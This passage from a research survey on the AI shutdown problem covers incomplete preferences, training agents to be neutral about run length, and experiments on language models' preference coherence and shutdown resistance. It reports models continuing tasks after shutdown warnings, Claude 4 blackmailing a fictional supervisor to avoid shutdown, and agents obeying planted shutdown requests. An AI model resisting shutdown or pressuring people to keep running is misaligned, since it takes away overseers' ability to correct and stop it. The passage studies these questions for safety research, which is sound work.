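In the comments, Thornley replied that trammelling can turn gaps into preferences but can't reverse preferences the agent already has. A neutral agent already prefers allowing shutdown to giving something up to resist it, so filling in its gaps wouldn't change that choice. This answers the worry about ordinary resistance, such as the paperclip agent's, but only partly answers Wentworth's example, where the swap makes the robot better off if the button isn't pressed. Under Neutrality+, the robot prefers such a swap if it gives up little enough to make it, which is the problem of managing the news again.

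Petersen argues that trammelling is limited. An agent that knows all the choices it will face starts out with several acceptable plans, and following one doesn't mean that it preferred it to the others. Once a mule that can't compare hay with water starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it didn't prefer the hay. If new options appear that the agent didn't foresee, some gaps in its preferences may in effect close, but Petersen proves a limit on how many. Under certain conditions, at least one option from each group of comparable options stays open. For a POST-agent, the trajectories of each length form one such group.

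Wentworth still objected that if the robot starts by picking a plan that involves blocking the button and then carries it out, it doesn't help that another plan was equally acceptable. Petersen agreed that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent shutdownable. The gaps are meant to make the agent willing to ignore shifts between lengths, and shutdownability also requires Thornley's other conditions. At the time, Petersen had not formally worked out how an agent that followed both the choice rule and those conditions would behave.

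### Redescribing the outcomes

Max Harms, who has proposed making corrigibility an agent's only goal, objects that we can restore standard utility theory by redescribing the outcomes. For example, we could treat each whole lottery as a single outcome whose utility is its Neutrality+ sum. The neutral agent then always chooses the outcome with the highest utility, so we no longer need to mention incomplete preferences.

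This redescription is legitimate, but it doesn't change what the agent does or make the theorems apply to it. The theorems' conditions concern trajectories and probability distributions over them. In the new description, X has utility 10, Y has utility 9, and the even mixture of X and Y is a third outcome with utility 1.9. The agent maximises utility, but Better Chances still fails for the original lotteries. Similarly, for utility indifference, a suitable redescription restored Option Set Independence without giving the agent a reason to manipulate its button.

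The objection does show that lacking a utility function of any kind can't be what makes an agent safe. The agent leaves its button alone because of how it treats the probability of each length, and designers have to train that behaviour however they describe it.

### Training agents to choose lengths at random

Thornley defines lacking a preference as choosing at random, so designers can aim for POST by training agents to choose randomly between lengths. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't encourage this, because some deterministic strategy is optimal whenever an agent can always tell which state it is in. Thornley and his colleagues therefore reduce the reward when an agent repeatedly chooses the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering its earlier choices.

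Suppose an agent plays twice, choosing a short or long option each time. It earns 1 each time it does as well as possible for the length it chose, but only 0.9 the second time if it repeats a length. If it always chooses the long option, it earns 1.9. If it chooses each length half the time at random, it earns 1.95 on average. It would earn 2 by alternating, but it can't remember which length it chose before.

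In 2024, Thornley and colleagues reported that this method worked well on simple agents. Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026), whose experiments Thorstad describes, trained deep reinforcement learning agents in small grid worlds. The agents move around collecting coins, and they can press a button that makes the game last longer. The researchers measured two things:

- **Neutrality** is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, about 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
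- **Usefulness** is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. An agent that collects 9 of the 10 coins it could have collected in that time scores 0.9.

The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. This is good evidence that the method can produce POST in simple environments, but weaker evidence that the resulting agents would leave their buttons alone, because neither measure tests whether an agent would give anything up to change the length of its trajectory. Thornley has called the link between choosing randomly and refusing such sacrifices a hypothesis. The two tend to go together in humans, and he expects the same of artificial agents.

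He also argues that ordinary training will strengthen the link. An agent fetching coffee may choose at random between two identical cups, but training will discourage it from bribing the barista for a particular one, because that wastes the user's money. However, the user often does care when the agent shuts down. If an agent could finish a valuable task by paying a little to stay on, ordinary training might reward it for paying.

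### Losing performance by ignoring length

Thorstad objects that POST-agents perform worse whenever a longer run would do more good. Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin in a short game or 10 in a long one. An ordinary agent extends the game and collects 10. A perfectly neutral agent extends it half the time and collects 5.5 on average, but still gets the maximum Usefulness score because it collects every coin available in the time it has. An agent that always extended the game but missed one coin would collect 9 and score only 0.9. The neutral agent's loss has no limit, since we can make the long game as valuable as we like. According to Thorstad, Cullen and colleagues know that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

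He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that they shouldn't pay their taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they would rather have kept the money. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely. Thornley considers a similar case and answers that the reasoning fails only for people who prefer paying and staying free to not paying and going to jail. The POST-agent has no such preference between trajectories of different lengths, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

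But Thorstad's complaint is about *our* standards, and Thornley's own example of recklessness supports it. An agent that makes money for its user can work legally for $1 or steal $2. If it is still running at the next timestep, it makes another $100. The chance of an early shutdown is 1% if it works and 99% if it steals. The agent steals because stealing makes $1 more whether or not it is shut down early. On average, the user gets $3 instead of $100.

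Thornley accepts this downside but argues that it is limited because the agent will let us shut it down and retrain it. For example, we could teach it to care about not breaking the law. It would then choose to work if it disliked stealing more than it valued the extra dollar. Such retraining deals with one kind of recklessness at a time, and only after someone has noticed it.

The loss is also smaller than it appears in the coin game. In deployment, a neutral agent would ignore the effect of its actions on the chance of an early shutdown and otherwise pursue its goals. It wouldn't toss a coin to decide how long to run. It could still avoid accidents, because Thornley defines shutdown as receiving a particular signal, and being hit by a car doesn't count. In his example, a rubbish-collecting robot expects 2 units of utility if it crosses a busy road now and 3 if it waits. The robot waits,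 because the shutdown signal is due at the same time either way.

Thorstad calls the remaining loss a safety tax and argues that whether it is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown in the first place.

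## Whether present AI systems fit the assumptions and the prediction

The three theorems apply only to agents whose preferences meet certain conditions, so whether they apply to current language models is an empirical question. Researchers have studied it mostly in separate experiments, some measuring how coherent the models' choices are and others giving models a chance to resist being shut down.

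### Transitivity in forced choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred. The pairs came from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. The researchers asked each question several times, with the outcomes in both orders, and looked for cycles, in which a model chose X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X. Cycles became rarer as models became more capable, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of random triples formed one.

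Those choices had no consequences for the models, but in *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), 20 models had to carry out whichever task they chose, such as answering one of two questions. More capable models again produced fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). Some models strongly favoured whichever option came first, or whichever came second. With those models excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions but only −0.25 for a set of workplace tasks. So part of the incoherence in weaker models came from a habit of choosing by position.

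Counting cycles tests only one part of Transitivity. It would miss violations like the coffee drinker's, which involve indifference and matter more for the proofs. To find those, researchers would need to know when a model is indifferent, which a forced choice doesn't reveal.

### Completeness when models may decline to choose

Mazeika and colleagues used decisiveness as a proxy for Completeness. Larger models gave more confident answers, and their answers changed less when the question was framed differently. But an agent can have either property without the other. The ice cream customer has a preferential gap but would still name a flavour if forced to. An agent that was indifferent between all outcomes would satisfy Completeness despite being completely indecisive.

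Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of picking a side. When the models compared abstract values such as privacy and truthfulness, between 48.2% and 100% of their answers were neutral, depending on the model. In concrete dilemmas, some Llama models still mostly picked a side, while small Mistral models almost never did.

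This shows that forced choices hide many missing preferences, but not that the missing preferences are gaps rather than indifference. The answer "equal preference" sounds like indifference, which Completeness allows. The answer "depends" may only mean that the question was too vague, since whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on the case. To test for gaps, we would have to improve one option slightly and see whether the answer stayed neutral.

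### Improving one of the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, ran a similar test, but with forced choices. They took 100 of the outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and wrote seven versions of each, from worst to best. They then had models choose between every version and 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A coherent model should never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

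On average, only 59.5% of the seven-step sequences passed. Scores ranged from 10.1% for a model with no training beyond predicting text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models could identify the better version, picking it in 97.3% of direct comparisons between two versions. A single small dip makes a sequence fail this strict test, and 77.2% of sequences did show a statistically significant trend.

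Ajayi and colleagues found no sign that larger models are more coherent. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 passed 41.3% of the time and the smaller GPT-5.4 mini passed 54.1%. Reasoning raised the scores of all three sizes of GPT-5.4 they tested but lowered GLM-4.5's from 79.5% to 70.7%.

The failures have been interpreted as intransitivity: the model prefers A to B, and an improved A to A, but B to the improved A. However, an agent with a preferential gap between A and B might choose between them at random, which would produce such failures without violating Transitivity. Random choice probably doesn't explain most of the failures, because the models usually gave nearly the same answer every time. The model's preferences might also change with the options on offer. Each comparison is a separate choice, so a cycle shows that the model violates Transitivity or Option Set Independence, but not which.

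### Adding an irrelevant option

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested more directly whether models' choices depend on the option set. They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios with different returns and risks, then added a third portfolio that was worse than both. Their index is 1 if adding the third portfolio doesn't change the odds of choosing one original portfolio over the other. The models scored between 0.122, which means the odds changed by a factor of about 15, and 0.920.

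This is a weaker violation than it sounds, because Option Set Independence concerns which option the agent prefers, not how strongly. If a model favours one portfolio by 100 to 1 and the extra option cuts this to about 6.5 to 1, the model still prefers the same portfolio. Buchanan and Foster report that the models' rankings were fairly stable and that the shifts became visible only near indifference. Their transitivity scores were also high, between 0.857 and 1. But a designer using utility indifference would want the agent to be near indifference, so instability there could matter.

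They also offered the models two identical portfolios. A model without position bias would choose each one half the time, but nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means equal odds. This is a problem for defining preference as reliable choice, as Thornley does in his 2025 paper, because a model that always picks the first of two identical options would count as preferring it. An experimenter would have to vary the order of the options before attributing any preference to the model.

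### Risk, planning and patience

The evidence on the First Theorem's other conditions is thinner. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models valued a lottery closer to the average value of its outcomes than smaller models did. An agent whose valuations always matched that average would satisfy Better Chances. Mazeika and colleagues also built 20 small scenarios in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. The value larger models placed on a starting point more closely matched the value of where it was likely to lead. This is some evidence of looking one step ahead, as Backward Induction requires, though the models were ranking descriptions rather than acting.

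The researchers measured patience by offering models a choice between $1,000 now and a different amount 1 to 60 months later. GPT-4o's choices closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, so distant rewards keep much of their value. Hyperbolic curves also fitted larger models' choices better. An agent that discounts this way may not stick to its current plans about its shutdown button.

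A model's patience may also depend on its instructions. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models chose later rewards when a prompt told them to focus on the future. And a model may not be as patient when it works on a task as when it answers questions about money it will never receive. But Minimal Patience is a weak condition, and an agent that spends an hour reading code before it writes any already gives up early progress for later gains.

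### From preferences to actions

The theorems also assume that agents reliably act on their preferences. Mazeika and colleagues tested something similar by asking models open-ended questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire. The largest models named the option they had given the highest utility only a little over 60% of the time.

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) asked whether models would work harder for outcomes they preferred. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these predicted 94.4% of new choices correctly. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a supposed competition. If a text won, the sponsor would fund an outcome the model had ranked either high or low. Blind judges preferred the text written for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.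 Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so the models were able to write better.

This result is more relevant to the Third Theorem than to the First, because it concerns what a model will give up rather than which option it will pick. Perhaps the models didn't believe in the sponsor. But it would be risky to infer from a model's answers about shutdown how hard it would try to avoid it.

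### Experiments on shutdown resistance

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, they warned each model that its next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted 88% to 95% of the time.

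When the researchers told the models more clearly to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance was still 67% when the instructions added that the models should comply even if this interfered with their task. It fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, attribute the resistance to ambiguous instructions, since the models had a task to finish and had not been told how to weigh it against the shutdown. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models once the instructions explained that the way to shut down was to keep requesting problems. It also disappeared when the models were told that the shutdown would wipe them so that a more capable system could replace them. A model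 that valued its own survival would have had more reason to resist then.

Thorstad gives four reasons not to generalise from the study by Schlatter and colleagues:

- The task involved no catastrophe or significant harm.
- It was one study of one task.
- Most of the resistance that survived clear instructions came from a single model.
- Further clarification could remove the resistance.

These are good reasons to doubt that models would resist shutdown in a catastrophe, which is Thorstad's topic. They count for less against Thornley's worry. He expects agents to manipulate their buttons in pursuit of ordinary goals, so an experiment with maths problems is relevant. A designer also can't rely on every operator to give perfectly clear instructions.

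Thorstad describes another experiment that is closer to a case of preventing a shutdown request. Aengus Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor was planning to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. The model tried to change a human's decision, but the scenario made that threat very easy to think of.

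### Shutdown requests during ordinary work

*ShutdownMod*, from October 2026, covers many more situations. It inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents doing software tasks and tested how seven models responded. It used six kinds of request at different points in 150 tasks or sessions, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

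Models failed to comply in 0.8% of trials on one set of tasks, 3.6% on another, and 1.4% in recorded sessions with real developers. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, at 11.7%. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

Without the signature check, the rates were much higher. On the set of tasks where resistance was most common:

| Model | With signature check | Without | Obeyed planted requests |
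|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |

The last column shows how often a model stopped because of an unauthorised request hidden in the data it was reading. The models that most often obeyed genuine requests without a signature check also tended to obey fake ones, so some apparent resistance is reasonable suspicion that a request may be fake.

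Suspicion doesn't explain all of the non-compliance. In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In these cases, the most common stated reason was that the task came first (25.8%). In another 18.5%, the model agreed to stop but then chose the action for postponing shutdown, which looks more like a mistake than resistance.

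In the trials with a signature check, models resisted least when the request said that the task had been cancelled and nobody would use their work. In the developer sessions, they failed to comply with 0.3% of these requests, compared with 2.7% of plain requests to stop. We would expect this from agents that care about their tasks, because they would gain little by continuing worthless work. But the message also made it clearer that the user no longer wanted the work, so the difference might again be due to clarity.

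### Why these results don't test the theorems

No experiment can refute a theorem. What experiments can show is whether real systems satisfy the conditions and have preferences about shutdown.

The existing experiments take place outside shutdown-influencing states. Schlatter and colleagues told their models that shutdown was coming, so the models had no reason to doubt it. Avoiding shutdown also took extra steps, so the break-even cost is more relevant than the First Theorem. *ShutdownMod* tests compliance with shutdown rather than prevention of it.

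Taking the task literally is compatible with Thornley's explanation, because a model that treats "finish these problems" as its goal prefers to continue, and the First Theorem doesn't depend on where a preference comes from. Compliance under clear instructions doesn't count against the theorem either. The instructions may have changed the model's preference, or they may have triggered a trained aversion to resisting, in which case the model violates the assumption of Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation. Almost any result would be consistent with the theorem, because nobody measured the models' preferences first.

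### A sharper test

*ShutdownMod* suggests placing the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, so that an agent can influence whether a shutdown request is sent. To connect the results with the theorems, we would also need to vary what the agent gives up to influence shutdown and what it gains by continuing.

*Beyond Mimicry* (Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck, 2025) came closest to this. Eight models played a game in which they chose 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. In one version, choosing 3 also led to a shutdown with an intensity between 0 and 10. Other versions replaced the shutdown with deletion or extra human oversight, or rewarded choosing 2 with free time. Of the 48 combinations of model and consequence, 26 showed no detectable trade-off, and only 5 showed what the researchers considered meaningfully coherent preferences.

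But avoiding the consequence never had to cost more than one point, and it isn't clear what a shutdown of intensity 4 would be. A better experiment would use work that the agent is actually doing. Suppose it can complete some number of items if it keeps running and 20 if it is shut down. It can leave the probability of shutdown at 0.5, lower it to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, and changing it costs a set number of items, whatever happens afterwards. Different kinds of agent would then behave differently:

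| Agent | 100 items if running, no cost | 40 items, cost 10 | 200 items, cost 10 | 200 items, cost 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises expected items | Prevent | Leave | Prevent | Prevent |
| Also has an aversion to manipulation worth 50 items | Leave | Leave | Prevent | Leave |
| Neutral about when it shuts down | Any of the three | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| Never manipulates | Leave | Leave | Leave | Leave |

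The third case matters most for safety because it is the only one that identifies the agent with a limited aversion. The first case separates a neutral agent from one that actively avoids manipulation, as long as the experimenters repeat it and shuffle the order of the options.

Several controls would help. The experimenters should first offer the agent the same gambles with no shutdown involved, to check that it prefers more items and responds sensibly to probabilities. They should run the test both with and without an explicit instruction not to influence shutdown, to distinguish an agent that takes its instructions literally from one with a broader disposition to influence shutdown. They could also include tasks that go worse the longer the agent runs, to see whether it tries to cause a shutdown. Finally, they could make the agent give up something at the start for items that mostly come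 much later, to see how its patience affects what it will give up.

Even this experiment would cover only goals that the agent receives in its instructions. *ShutdownMod* notes that agents might resist more when pursuing goals they acquired in training, and proposes testing models deliberately given such goals. An agent might also behave differently if it recognised the test. Outside judges rated how likely the *ShutdownMod* transcripts were to be evaluations. Transcripts based on standard benchmarks received average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98, while those based on real developer sessions scored 0.79, close to the 0.81 for records of ordinary use.
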